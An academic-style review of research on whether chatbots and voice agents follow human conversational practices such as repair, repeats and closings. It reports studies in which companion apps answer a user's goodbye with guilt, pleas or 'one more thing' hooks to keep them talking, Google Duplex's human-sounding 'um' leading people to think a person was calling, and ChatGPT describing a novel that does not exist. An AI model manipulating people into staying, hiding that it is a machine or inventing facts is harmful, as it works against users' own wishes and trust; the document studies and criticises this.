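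One museum visitor, Tom, has trouble ending a conversation with the robot Pepper. He says goodbye and wishes it a good day, and Pepper asks, "Do you have to leave?" Tom apologises and says that he has to go. After some confusion over the robot's arm movements, they wish each other a good day, but Pepper asks again whether he has to leave. "Yes, yes," Tom says, more loudly, and he says goodbye once more. Pepper replies, "Hello." Tom and his companion, Ana, ignore it and walk out.

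Pepper's first question was reasonable, because Tom had said goodbye without a preliminary "well" or "okay", and people usually give a reason for going. Moore's advice to treat a user's "goodbye" as a pre-closing would also allow one more question. But after the two had wished each other a good day, neither should have had to speak again. Pepper could not treat any remark as the last one, so each farewell started a new exchange. Tom and Ana eventually left as people leave a machine, once they stopped treating it as someone they could offend.

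Throughout, Tom and Ana had been controlling what the robot could hear by leaning towards it and speaking loudly and clearly when they addressed it, and lowering their voices for each other. In another recording, three men are playing cards while ChatGPT explains the game to one of them, Cédric. He asks it how many cards each player gets. Guillaume, who knows the game, holds up three fingers and mouths the word "three". ChatGPT says that ten is usual. Guillaume shakes his head and holds up three fingers again, and when Cédric says that his friend would prefer three, ChatGPT agrees that three is perfect to start with. The third player laughs under his breath. Guillaume's silent prompting and the third player's quiet laugh depend on knowing what the telephone can and cannot pick up.

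Emma, who is visually impaired and had never used a voice agent before, pointed a phone at a newspaper and asked ChatGPT to read it to her. When it agreed, she said "okay", and it began, "Dear citiz–" and stopped. It also stopped when she said "yes", "all right", "absolutely" and "there you go". In total, words that listeners normally use to encourage a speaker to continue interrupted the reading five times. One "yes" did not interrupt it, because she whispered it.

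After the fifth interruption, Emma twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue. She made no more such responses in the remaining few minutes, and ChatGPT read without stopping. Rudaz and colleagues interpret the click as the moment she began to treat her own "there you go" as a slip. The timing fits, but she may have fallen silent because the reading was finally under way.

In the NCF's pattern for instructions, the user says "ok" to ask the agent for the next part. ChatGPT's words generally fitted what Emma had said, and once it resumed where it had stopped. The problem was its timing, which a test using written transcripts cannot detect. Newer voice systems may distinguish "okay" from an interruption, so these recordings are evidence about the voice mode of 2025.

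Rudaz and colleagues chose three excerpts for close analysis. They already knew the people in both home recordings, and one of the researchers was the third man at the card table. They therefore cannot say how often listeners get cut off or how quickly most people adapt. But they can show the extra work people do, such as whispering and mouthing numbers, which would not appear in ChatGPT's log of the conversation. An analyst with only that log would see Cédric ask how many cards each player gets, but not that Guillaume had already answered him.

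People also fill gaps for machines that have no speech recognition. *When a Robot Comes to Life* (Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik, 2022) analyses 60 seconds of a Swedish family with one such machine, a palm-sized toy robot called Cozmo. After scanning a visitor's face, Cozmo rolls towards him and says his name, "Niklas". He turns to it and says, "Yeah, hello." His reply made the sound of his name the first half of an exchange of greetings. Within the same minute, the family also treated the toy as an object to inspect, so a person who returns a robot's greeting does not necessarily hold it to the other rules of conversation.

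### Who repairs a typed chat

Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, argue that in typed chats with ChatGPT it is mainly the user who has to notice misunderstandings. They maintain that a system can generate suitable text without understanding any, and that chatbots recover from trouble by using the feedback people give them.

The claim about who does the work is easier to check than the claim about understanding, because a transcript can show whether the chatbot or the user pointed out the trouble. An apology and a corrected answer look the same whether or not the chatbot understood. People also need feedback to find out that they have been misunderstood. Jim learned how Bonnie had taken "What gun." only when she challenged him.

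In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) counted such moves in large collections of logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, in which one person plays an automated assistant and another plays the customer. A language model labelled every turn. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled ten dialogues from each collection by hand, and they agreed with one another reasonably well (average kappa of 0.71).

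Users repaired or reworded their requests in about 23 per cent of their turns with the real systems, compared with 7 per cent when a person played the assistant. Trouble also tended to persist in WildChat, where a user's first response to the model had about a 12 per cent chance of dealing with a misunderstanding. If it did, the next response had a 30 per cent chance of doing so too. Some users left the conversation but kept trying to complete the task, and in 10.7 per cent of WildChat sessions the user repeated or reworded something they had asked in the previous half hour.

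Shaikh and colleagues use "repair" more narrowly than Schegloff does. In their example, a user corrects how the listener took an earlier turn by saying, "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python." They put questions about what someone meant in a separate category, clarifications.

They report that users asked for clarification in 6 per cent of turns and the models in 2 per cent. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2 per cent of their turns, so the figures do not show that the models asked less often than a person in their position. The models may still have asked too rarely, because their users had more misunderstandings to put right, and the requests in the real logs were probably less predictable than the bookings in MultiWOZ.

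The clearest difference was in length. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for people playing the assistant. In NC-Bench, models also tended to keep explaining after the user said "okay" or "thanks". *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors*, which drew on 100 real conversations with a customer service chatbot, lists giving too much information among the errors it studied.

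These counts cover far more conversations than anyone could transcribe closely, but they depend on a model's labels, leave out what users did away from the keyboard, and describe OpenAI's earlier models. Their general direction is still consistent with the closer studies, in which Emma, Tom and the woman asking for a telephone number all adjusted to the machine.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, collected a smaller set of logs, a year of ChatGPT histories from 36 American undergraduates (10,536 messages). Some students overruled the model's approach ("no, I don't want to ever use ifelse function in my code"). Some rejected an answer with "that's wrong" and restated the problem. Others insisted on their own answer ("i said its A, so say that"). Unlike most listeners in Schegloff and colleagues' recordings, these students did not hedge their corrections.

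Several students, however, became more polite after the model failed. When ChatGPT kept giving wrong answers and apologising in a logic quiz, one student patiently asked the question again and reassured it that "there is no issue tho". Ammari and colleagues suggest that such students were coaxing the system back into working order. But people are also polite out of habit, and the messages alone are not enough to tell which explains the students' politeness.

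### Leaving without a goodbye

Most of NC-Bench's closing items depend on satisfied users saying that they are satisfied. Ammari and colleagues found "thank you" or "thanks" in only 31 messages across the students' 1,631 chats, so fewer than 2 per cent of the chats contained either phrase. The count leaves out closers such as "ok" and "got it", but it suggests that students usually left once they had their answer.

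Students also left when the answer was bad. One student looking for recent fiction for young adults received a detailed description of a novel that does not exist. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT could only suggest bookshops and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and let the session lapse. Ammari and colleagues found that students also left quietly after the model gave citations it could not support, and they interpret this as a sign of distrust.

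That interpretation is plausible for the missing novel but hard to confirm, because a student who has lost interest leaves in the same way. Nobody in a chat window asks why the user has gone silent, as someone on the telephone might, so the log has no next turn to analyse. A company that counted every chat ending without a complaint as a success would include the chat about the invented book.

Goodbyes are more common where people come to chat. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that users said goodbye in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations with an app called Flourish, and 11.8 per cent of 2,198 conversations from research on loneliness, where each session was limited to 15 minutes. Goodbyes became more likely as conversations went on, and more than half the conversations of the most heavily engaged users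 included one. Designers of companion apps therefore have more reason to get the closing right than designers of homework helpers, and the users who have talked to an app longest are the most likely to notice a mistake.

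## Experiments on whether human patterns help users

The transcripts show how people adjusted to a machine, but not whether they would have done better with a different one. Experiments can test that by varying only the machine's behaviour. The results depend on what the researchers measure. Some researchers record outcomes, such as whether a task succeeded, how long it took, or whether people who wanted to leave did. Others ask people what they thought, which is easier but can give a different answer.

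### Guessing instead of asking

Jim found out which gun Bonnie meant and why she wanted it before he answered her request. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what language models do when a request arrives incomplete. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and needs 60. In the split version, the user's first message is only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"

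A person would probably ask how many snowballs Jay needs, but the models often guessed. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, scores were 39 per cent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 out of 100 on arithmetic and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models that received all the pieces together as a list kept about 95 per cent of their original score, so the rewording did not cause the drop.

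Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs on a given instruction were only 16 per cent worse than before, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice made single answers steadier but did little for conversations, where a small early difference affects every later turn.

The loss also depended on the task. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, the models did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences was a small request that the model could complete before moving on to the next, whereas the snowball problem is a single request that stays open for several turns, as Bonnie's did.

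Laban and colleagues think that models answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions and then keep relying on them. On four of the six tasks, the models usually attempted a full answer on the first turn, but on code and arithmetic the timing varied enough to compare early and late attempts. On those two tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth.

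This is only a correlation, and part of it may come from how they measured timing. A simulated conversation stops as soon as the model gets the answer right. If they measured timing against the turns that actually took place, a model that was right on its first attempt would always count as having waited until the end, however early it answered.

The experiment does not isolate the value of asking, either. The simulated user would normally answer if a model asked how many snowballs Jay needed, but it also supplied another piece of information on the next turn if the model guessed wrongly. Real users may not know that anything is missing, or may accept a confident wrong answer, so asking could help them more than it helped here. Laban and colleagues also expect their simulation to understate the problem, because it guarantees that the model eventually gets everything it needs. They cite an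 experiment in which people with a full instruction in front of them passed on all of it only 34 per cent of the time.

### Newer models and attempted remedies

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. The report dates from February 2026 and does not cover later models.

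A later study, Handa and Azad's *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), found a smaller loss on a different kind of task. It tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 750 factual questions whose answers depend on several documents, using systems that search for documents before answering. Splitting the question over several turns lowered answer quality by 11.7 per cent when the system searched with everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3 per cent when it searched with only the latest message. A message such as "it was created by the person who voices that character" is a poor search query by itself because it is a clue to a question that has not yet been answered.

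Telling models to expect an incomplete request spread over several turns does not help much. In the conference version of their paper, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that it raised scores by about 1 per cent. Training seems to work better. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they themselves would respond to the complete request. These models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-turn performance.

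Chen and colleagues used no stronger model as a teacher, so the model must already have had the skill. This fits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that the drop comes from a breakdown between user and model, not from a lack of capability. It also suggests that developers can correct a model's failure to wait for missing details.

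### When the user repairs the misunderstanding

Laban and colleagues also tested a form of repair. After giving the last piece of the instruction, the simulated user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, restated all the requirements in a list, and asked it to try again. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. When the model received the same list at the start of a new conversation, it scored 90.9. The earlier answers evidently still lowered the model's score after the repair, and Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong.

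It would be strange for people to deal with trouble in a conversation by starting over, and Jim and Bonnie never had to do so in their call.

The simulated user also had an advantage over most real users, because it knew that the answers were wrong. A more realistic version, in which the user repeated all the earlier requirements in every message, brought GPT-4o's score only to 65.3. Handa and Azad found that similar repetition nearly removed the loss for some of their search systems, so how much repetition helps depends on how the system uses the user's messages.

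These results show how well a model responds to a user's repair. They do not compare ways for the chatbot to handle a breakdown, such as asking the user to rephrase, offering a guess for confirmation, or listing options. Precise questions save people work when they talk to each other. Testing whether a chatbot's "Do you mean your savings account?" does the same for users would need human participants, because rephrasing takes a simulated user no effort.

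### Satisfaction with a model that draws people out

Some requests are incomplete because the user does not yet know what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) tested a model trained to help such people work it out. Each of 75 participants wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants: the trained model, the Qwen3-8B model it was based on, or that Qwen3-8B model with extra instructions. They exchanged at least eight turns and rated the interaction and the finished writing from 1 to 10.

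The trained model got the best average ratings for both, and its users spent less time. Of those users, 84 per cent rated the interaction 8 or higher, compared with 80 per cent for the ordinary model and 72 per cent for the one with extra instructions. If the three groups were equal in size, those figures stand for 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained model led the ordinary one by only one person. The time saved was measured rather than rated, so it may be better evidence, though quicker writing is not necessarily better. Participants judged their own work and may have rated it higher because they enjoyed making it.

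### Sounding like a person

Ratings and results differed more clearly in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used a game in which one partner describes an abstract figure made of geometric shapes and the other picks it out of ten. Over 50 rounds, the partners swap roles and learn after each round whether the choice was right. Pairs of people soon settle on short names. A figure first described at length as a dancer with a raised arm may end up as "leaping dancer".

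In the first experiment, 109 students played with another student or with GPT-5, without knowing which. Pairs of students went from 81 per cent correct in the first ten rounds to 93 per cent in the last ten, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to six. Pairs of a student and GPT-5 went from 54 to about 70 per cent and were still using about 30 words at the end. Two copies of GPT-5 started at 56 per cent and were almost perfect by the fourth block of ten rounds, but their descriptions stayed above 50 words.

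GPT-5 could therefore settle on shared descriptions, though not with a person. Part of the trouble was that it mostly described triangles and squares, while students mostly compared the figures to things. GPT-5 also failed to favour descriptions that had just worked. Other speakers were more likely to reuse these, but GPT-5, when describing figures to a student, was no more likely to reuse a successful description than a failed one. In Heritage's terms, the student had shown how they understood the description, and GPT-5 did not build on that understanding.

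Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions short and make them shorter as the game went on. In a second experiment with 142 participants, its partners rated this version higher than the default for helpfulness, seeing things from their point of view, using shared history and adapting to them. They believed it was human 59 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for the default. Accuracy also improved, by a barely statistically significant margin, but remained far below that of human pairs.

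The instruction improved GPT-5's ratings as a partner much more than its accuracy, so a company that relied on the ratings would wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved. The finding comes from one game, played by students at one university and by GPT-5 with little time to reason. Jones and colleagues also cite a similar game in which pairs of models got worse over time, so GPT-5's success when paired with itself may not carry over to other models or materials.

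They explain the gap by saying that partners need compatible ways of seeing things before they can build on each other's words. Copying the words is not enough, and models already do a lot of it. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured how much more likely each side in real ChatGPT conversations was to use a common noun when the other had just used it. The increase was about 14 percentage points for users, close to the 10 to 13 points found in two collections of dialogue between people, and 44 points for ChatGPT. The logs cover older models, and it is unclear from them whether the copying helped users. They do suggest that people bring ordinary conversational habits to a machine, which designers could use to help or exploit them.

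### Answering a goodbye

The closing of a conversation offers the clearest test, because a person who says goodbye has told the system that they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, examines how companion apps respond to goodbyes. Its counts of goodbyes in real conversations show that many users announce that they are leaving.

De Freitas and colleagues first audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out." They did this 200 times per app, and two people classified the replies. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used what they call emotional manipulation. The proportion ranged from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and is run as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.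 The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot would suffer, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the farewell, or described holding the user back.

An experiment with 1,161 participants tested how the apps' messages affect people, which the audit did not measure. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell when told to, and received one of six replies taken from the apps or modelled on them. Participants could then end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

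| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care…" (control) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?…" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?…" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?…" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "…before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

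All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the control. The promise of "one more thing" had by far the largest effect, with a standardised difference of 1.31 in the number of messages (0.8 is conventionally large). In another experiment, with 1,160 participants, it worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

In that later experiment, people who were told there was one more thing were more curious than the control group but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than that group did. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43 per cent were polite about it. One told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". A goodbye in return would have let them leave, but a question or a plea called for another reply, and many people gave one to a machine.

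In this experiment, the human pattern served the user's stated purpose, while the alternatives served the app's. The setting was somewhat artificial because participants were told to say goodbye and had agreed to a paid session. They may have been less eager to leave than someone with a reason to go, or more eager because the required time was up. But participants were randomly assigned to the replies, so the replies caused the difference.

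The strongest reply is the one closest to what people do when they reopen a closing, and to Moore's advice on answering a user's "goodbye". But the chatbot sent the same line to everyone in that group, whatever they had discussed. A final question such as "Did you find what you were looking for?" might still uncover an unsolved problem, though De Freitas and colleagues did not test it. A designer who judged that question by how long people stayed could not tell whether it helped them or only kept them talking.

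Asking people would not reliably expose the hook either. In a final experiment, 1,137 participants read one of the exchanges and imagined that it came from an app they used. On a 100-point scale of intention to stop using the app, the reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm scored 74 and the plea not to leave scored 70, against 46 for a neutral reply. The promise of one more thing, which had held people longest, scored lowest at 43, no worse than the neutral reply, although participants recognised it as more manipulative. The experiment measured intentions about an imaginary app and did not track whether real users left.

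### Repeats and sequence closers

None of these experiments varied whether a model repeats a sentence on request or stops after the user says "Got it", the two patterns that models most often failed in NC-Bench's basic conversations. Laban and colleagues found that models' long replies tended to contain more assumptions, which gives some indirect support to Moore's advice to begin with a short answer. But they measured success on tasks, and needlessly explaining family resemblance a second time would not change a task score.

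A simple, direct test would have participants learn a topic from one of two chatbots that gave the same explanations. One would stop when participants said they had understood, and the other would continue. Researchers could compare how long participants took, what they remembered and how many more questions they asked, and only then which chatbot they preferred. The test would be worth running in speech as well as text, since listeners can't skip an unwanted explanation as readers can and have to sit through it or interrupt.

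## Whether human norms are fair targets

An experiment might show that people learn more from a chatbot that stops explaining after "Got it", but it would not show whether a chatbot that carries on has failed at conversation or is merely less useful. Moore and colleagues define conversational competence as the ability to engage in natural conversation, and they hold that practices such as repeating a turn or closing a sequence belong to the infrastructure of communication, whatever the topic. On this view, a model that explains family resemblance twice has failed as a conversational partner, even if the user didn't mind.

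The claim that these practices work for any topic has good support. Bonnie's request remained open through a long exchange about her drama class, and speakers of twelve languages repair and expand their adjacency pairs in much the same ways. But the practices may still depend on the channel or on who is talking. Moore and colleagues describe natural conversation as the standard way people interact through language, "especially face to face", and a typed exchange with a language model differs from that in both respects.

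Researchers had this doubt long before language models. Jönsson and Dahlbäck, in *Talking to a computer is not like talking to your best friend*, questioned the assumption that dialogue with a computer should resemble human dialogue as closely as possible. They asked whether users would need to be polite to a computer by hinting at what they wanted, and they pointed out that a screen presents words faster than speech does. They cited a study by Reilly in which 26 people typed queries to an expert they knew was human. The users hardly ever typed the affirmations and go-ahead signals common in speech, and they rarely signalled a misunderstanding. Reilly thought this made misunderstandings more likely, and wanted designers to develop substitutes suited to typing. A change of channel can therefore remove the usual form of a practice without removing the need for it.

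### Rules people orient to and rules a program runs

A more basic objection concerns what conversational rules are. Several contributors to the 1990 volume *Computers and Conversation* tried to build findings from CA into computer systems. Graham Button argued in his chapter, *Going up a Blind Alley*, that this was a mistake. Button worked in ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life, from which CA grew. According to Hirst's (1991) long review of the volume, *Does Conversation Analysis Have a Role in Computational Linguistics?*, Button saw the rules of conversation as resources that people orient to on particular occasions, not as causes of talk in the way that a program's rules cause its output.

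Hirst borrows an example from Heritage in which the rule is that people greet only their acquaintances, and a man greets somebody he has never met. He may have broken the rule. But if the stranger is a new colleague, he is more likely using the rule to treat the colleague as an acquaintance. Replies can also change how earlier remarks are understood. "Can you tell me how to get to your place by bus?" may be a request for directions or a hint that the speaker would like a lift, and the listener's reply helps to settle which. Button thought that a program with a fixed rule that answers follow questions could not handle this.

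Chapman (1992), in *Computer Rules, Conversational Rules*, sets out the contrast on which Button's argument depends.

| Rules in a program | Rules of conversation |
|---|---|
| The program represents them explicitly | People typically use them without representing them |
| They cause the behaviour they describe | They do not cause behaviour |
| The computer cannot violate them | People can violate them, and they still apply |
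| They have the force of mathematical laws | They have the force of social norms |

Chapman's example is the rule that you shake hands with someone you have just been introduced to. You can refuse, but the other person may think you rude, and you may get a bad reputation. The rule still applies if you break it.

Button concluded that a computer could at best produce a "simulacrum" of conversation. He returned to the subject with Wes Sharrock in *On simulacrums of conversation* (Button and Sharrock, 1995). Fordham and Gilbert (1995), in *On the nature of rules and conversation*, summarise both works as claiming that computers will never converse with people, because computers and people use rules in fundamentally different ways.

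### The replies to Button

Hirst sees no contradiction between being a computer and using rules as resources. A program can store its rules as statements, reason about them, and invoke one because of the effect it will have. An answer can change how the program interprets a question only if the program expects answers after questions. Button had objected that no rule lists every circumstance in which it applies. Hirst points to work in artificial intelligence on deciding new cases by comparing them with old ones, much as judges do. In any case, Hirst thinks designers need only build systems whose conversations are "usefully similar" to human ones, whatever Button calls them.

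The other contributors disagreed about how much to concede to Button. Michael Norman and Peter Thomas accepted his point but thought it irrelevant, since designers can take inspiration from CA without claiming to run its rules. David Frohlich and Paul Luff maintained that they had built aspects of CA directly into their program, which advised people on British welfare benefits. Nigel Gilbert and two colleagues showed that a computer can parse sequences of adjacency pairs with a grammar. Hirst doubted that this proved much, because analysing a finished conversation is easier than taking part in one.

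Chapman agrees with Button that these programs turned conversational rules into something else, but denies that all computing works this way. On an Ethernet network, only one computer may transmit at a time. The individual computers do not contain this rule, and could not enforce it if they did, because none of them can predict when another is about to start. When two transmit at once, as often happens, they detect the collision and resend their messages, so the rule governs what happens even after they have broken it. Chapman does not suggest that an Ethernet controller cares about the rule. The network lacks the force of a social norm, and Chapman considers this the hard problem.

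Language models have made much of what Button originally criticised obsolete. Frohlich and Luff wrote rules for which kinds of turn could follow which, whereas a language model learns such patterns from text and can depart from them, as the chatbot did after "Got it". Fordham and Gilbert had already argued that Button misunderstood the scope of computation, and contrasted formal grammars with the "micro-rules" of neural networks.

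It is also difficult to say whether the rules have the same social force for a chatbot. A person who goes on explaining after "Got it" risks seeming condescending and may have to justify it. A user can demand the same justification from a chatbot and will probably get an apology, but the chatbot does not have to face the user socially afterwards. Chapman suggested that a system might become subject to norms by accounting for its actions, repairing misunderstandings, and negotiating over whose fault they were. Current models do something like all three, but we cannot tell from a transcript whether a norm binds them or they can only talk as if it did.

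Designers can leave that question open. As Chapman says, whether rules taken from CA make an interface easier to use is an engineering question that only trials can answer. If Button is right, NC-Bench measures the quality of an imitation of conversation, but a bank may still want to buy a good imitation. His argument is a stronger objection to the word "competence" in the benchmark's description than to the benchmark's use.

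### Whether users treat machines as partners

Even if a machine could take part in a conversation, its users may not treat it as a participant. Reeves (2019), in *Conversation considered harmful?*, observes that people talk to their cats and to voice recorders without expecting to be understood. He thinks few would seriously say they had "had a conversation" with a voice assistant. On his account, users have to fit the device into their own conversation because it cannot fit itself in.

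Reeves and Porcheron (2022), in *Conversational AI*, describe a family at dinner with an Amazon Echo. Susan asks the others how to tell Alexa that she has bought some of the things on her shopping list. Because she has said its name, Alexa reads out the list. She then tells Alexa directly that she has bought everything, and it reads out the list again. Carl suggests a command that should work. The family looks for better wording instead of asking Alexa what it thought Susan meant, as they might have asked a guest. Reeves and Porcheron conclude that designers should pay more attention to how people manage such devices than to making the devices better participants. Reeves calls his alternative "conversation-sensitive design", meaning systems that fit into and around people's conversations.

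In the Echo recordings, people give the device commands, which makes it look less like a partner than a chatbot might. Some students, however, reassured ChatGPT when it made mistakes, and people say goodbye to companion apps. Reeves expects better technology to make little difference, because people and machines will still have access to different parts of a situation. This seems right in the case of Guillaume's three fingers, which ChatGPT could not see. But this difference in access is also a reason to keep some human practices as targets, since users have more to correct when a machine misses more of what is going on.

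Hirst mentions an experiment by Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology, in which students asked a supposed counsellor yes/no questions and received random answers. Some students reinterpreted their own question so that the answer would make sense. If people can do this with random replies, a smooth conversation in which the user never objects is weak evidence that a chatbot's replies were appropriate.

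### Human-like and better

Users may differ in how they understand a talking machine. In *Towards human-like spoken dialogue systems*, Edlund, Gustafson and colleagues (2008) propose that people make sense of one by comparing it with something familiar. Some use an interface metaphor, in which saying "Bath" to a ticket system is like choosing Bath on a web form, while others use a human metaphor, in which the system is someone to talk to. When eight people used one of their partly simulated systems, six gave feedback such as "uh-huh" at every opportunity and two never did. Reeves and Moore could each find users in this group who fit their view, but the group is far too small to show how common each kind is.

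Edlund and colleagues do not assume that human-like behaviour improves every system. It suits a system that users are meant to treat as a person, but may confuse users of one that works like a form. They also measure human-likeness separately from quality. If people's pauses before replying fall within a certain range, the most human-like system matches that range, and a faster system scores worse. NC-Bench similarly measures how well AI can converse "like humans do". A high score is therefore evidence that a system resembles people, but designers need other evidence that the resemblance is useful.

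Designers can also imitate people selectively. Edlund and colleagues imagine an "android" metaphor, under which a system might take turns and handle errors as people do but not show or interpret emotion. They add a principle of symmetry, under which a system that carries out tasks should understand the kinds of thing it can produce. Alma broke this principle when it asked "What do you mean?" about a request for flights, because it could not have understood the answer.

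### Whether grading talk is a category mistake

The analysts who tried a holiday customer's lead-in on a bank's chatbot have a different objection, to grading. They point out that conversation analysts describe talk without rating it, as a geologist describes pebbles without calling them good or bad. Critics fault language models for guessing too early and saying too much, but the analysts find the same behaviour in recordings of people, including a salesperson making a cold call and a caller to a window company. These conversations may be bad, but the people in them still use ordinary turns, sequences and repair. The analysts therefore argue that calling a model less "conversational" for the same behaviour is a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating something as if it belonged to a kind it does not.

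This charge is separate from Button's. Reeves (2021), in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, also uses Ryle's term "category mistake" to describe what Button and three co-authors criticised in 1995, which was the use of words such as "intelligence" and "understanding" for what software does.

Yet the critics of grading end by proposing turn-taking, repair, sequence organisation and the other general structures of talk as criteria for evaluating anything called conversational. It is unclear what these criteria could measure if nobody can be better or worse at using those structures.

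The two claims are compatible if the criteria test whether a system takes part in these practices at all, without ranking the different ways people do so. The Medicare chatbot that answered "thanks" with advice on phrasing questions had no means of treating a sequence as closed. A person who keeps explaining after "Got it" does, and may be continuing because they doubt that the listener has understood. On this reading, a single wrong reply is weak evidence. A test would also need to establish whether the system can ever let a sequence close and what it does when the user objects.

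The claims conflict if the criteria are used to score one model as 91 per cent conversational and another as 75. Moore and colleagues could answer that speakers often judge each other. Susan told Steven "That's better" when he finally counted correctly, and friends minded when a student picked up the telephone without speaking. A test of whether users would treat a reply as a lapse would therefore stay within CA. But NC-Bench does not observe users, so its accepted labels are predictions about what they would treat as a lapse.

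Companies also grade talk, and they can do so without misunderstanding what conversation is. A sales manager can mark down the cold caller for guessing wrongly because the purpose of the call is to win a customer, and CA helps the manager see exactly where the call went wrong. A benchmark can also base its standard on purpose if its makers say what the conversation is for. A single score for conversation in general obscures the different purposes it serves for a bank, a tutor and a companion app.

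### The "um" and its consequences

A system that imitates people can also deceive them. Duplex's well-placed "um" helped it sound like a person who was about to ask for something. Albert and colleagues report that once Duplex began its calls by announcing itself as Google's automated booking service, businesses apparently started ignoring the calls as spam. If so, the service had worked partly because people did not know that a machine was calling.

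Deception of this kind also affects people who are not talking to a machine. After Google demonstrated Duplex, viewers of an online video of a restaurant booking searched the call for signs that the caller was artificial. One pointed to a pause of 1.5 seconds, and another to the caller's directness. Journalists later discovered that the caller was human. Nothing was wrong with the booking, and the viewers would probably have ignored the pause if they had not been expecting a machine. Two researchers who analysed the comments concluded that artificial agents should always identify themselves, because otherwise people will sometimes mistake each other for machines.

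This is a strong objection to "um" as a disguise, but most sequence practices do not depend on one. A caller can know that a voice is synthetic and still want it to repeat a telephone number. Even "um" might serve as a warning that a request is coming, although "one moment" would cover a delay just as well without suggesting a hesitating person. In the reply that NC-Bench prints as correct, "Glad to help clarify!", the system claims a feeling that the pattern does not require, since "okay" or a blank reply would also pass. Shop assistants say such things without much feeling too, and few users of a clearly labelled chatbot will be misled. The problem is more serious when a companion app tells somebody who is trying to leave that it exists solely for them.

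### "What did you say?"

Moore and colleagues define a repeat request as a sign that the user had trouble hearing the previous turn. Users don't have to hear typed messages, so somebody who types "What did you say?" may be confused, annoyed or objecting. People also ask for repeats in speech when they have heard perfectly well, as Heather did when she asked Kelly "A week till what."

The low scores on repeats therefore matter mainly for voice assistants. If a caller asks a pharmacy's assistant to repeat the dosage and it rewords the whole instruction, the caller has to work out whether the dosage has changed.

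Machines also have trouble understanding users, and the human forms can then mislead them. Hirst describes an experiment by Pirkko Raudaskoski, whose participants telephoned what they took to be an automated message service, though Raudaskoski was typing in what they said and reading out the system's replies. One caller wanted to leave a message for Eve. The system checked this, failed to understand her confirmation, and asked what she wanted to do. She took this as her cue to dictate the message, that Judy was at home. It asked "Do what?", and she repeated the message. The system had understood none of these replies, but when it listed its options, she concluded that it had finished with Eve's message, and she started one for Fred.

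Raudaskoski concluded that a machine should not copy the ways people start repairs, and should show exactly where it failed to understand. Hirst adds that people respond to "What?" by simplifying their grammar or repeating themselves, which does not help if the machine's problem is with the meaning. A machine that has not understood should still ask, since its users cannot otherwise know that anything is wrong, but there is good reason for it to ask more explicitly than a person would.

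### After "thanks"

Among people, "thanks" can end an exchange, and the other person may say nothing. NC-Bench accordingly counts a blank reply as a pass. Most chat products, however, reply to every message, which rules out silence, the easiest option for people. A blank reply would probably appear as an empty box, and the user might think the software had crashed. People who message each other have a better solution, a thumbs-up on the last message, which acknowledges it without calling for another.

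The fair requirement in typed chat is therefore narrower than the human norm. The chatbot should not reopen what the user has closed, and a short acknowledgement is enough. It is unclear how much users depend on even this, since the students whose logs Ammari and colleagues collected seldom typed "thanks".

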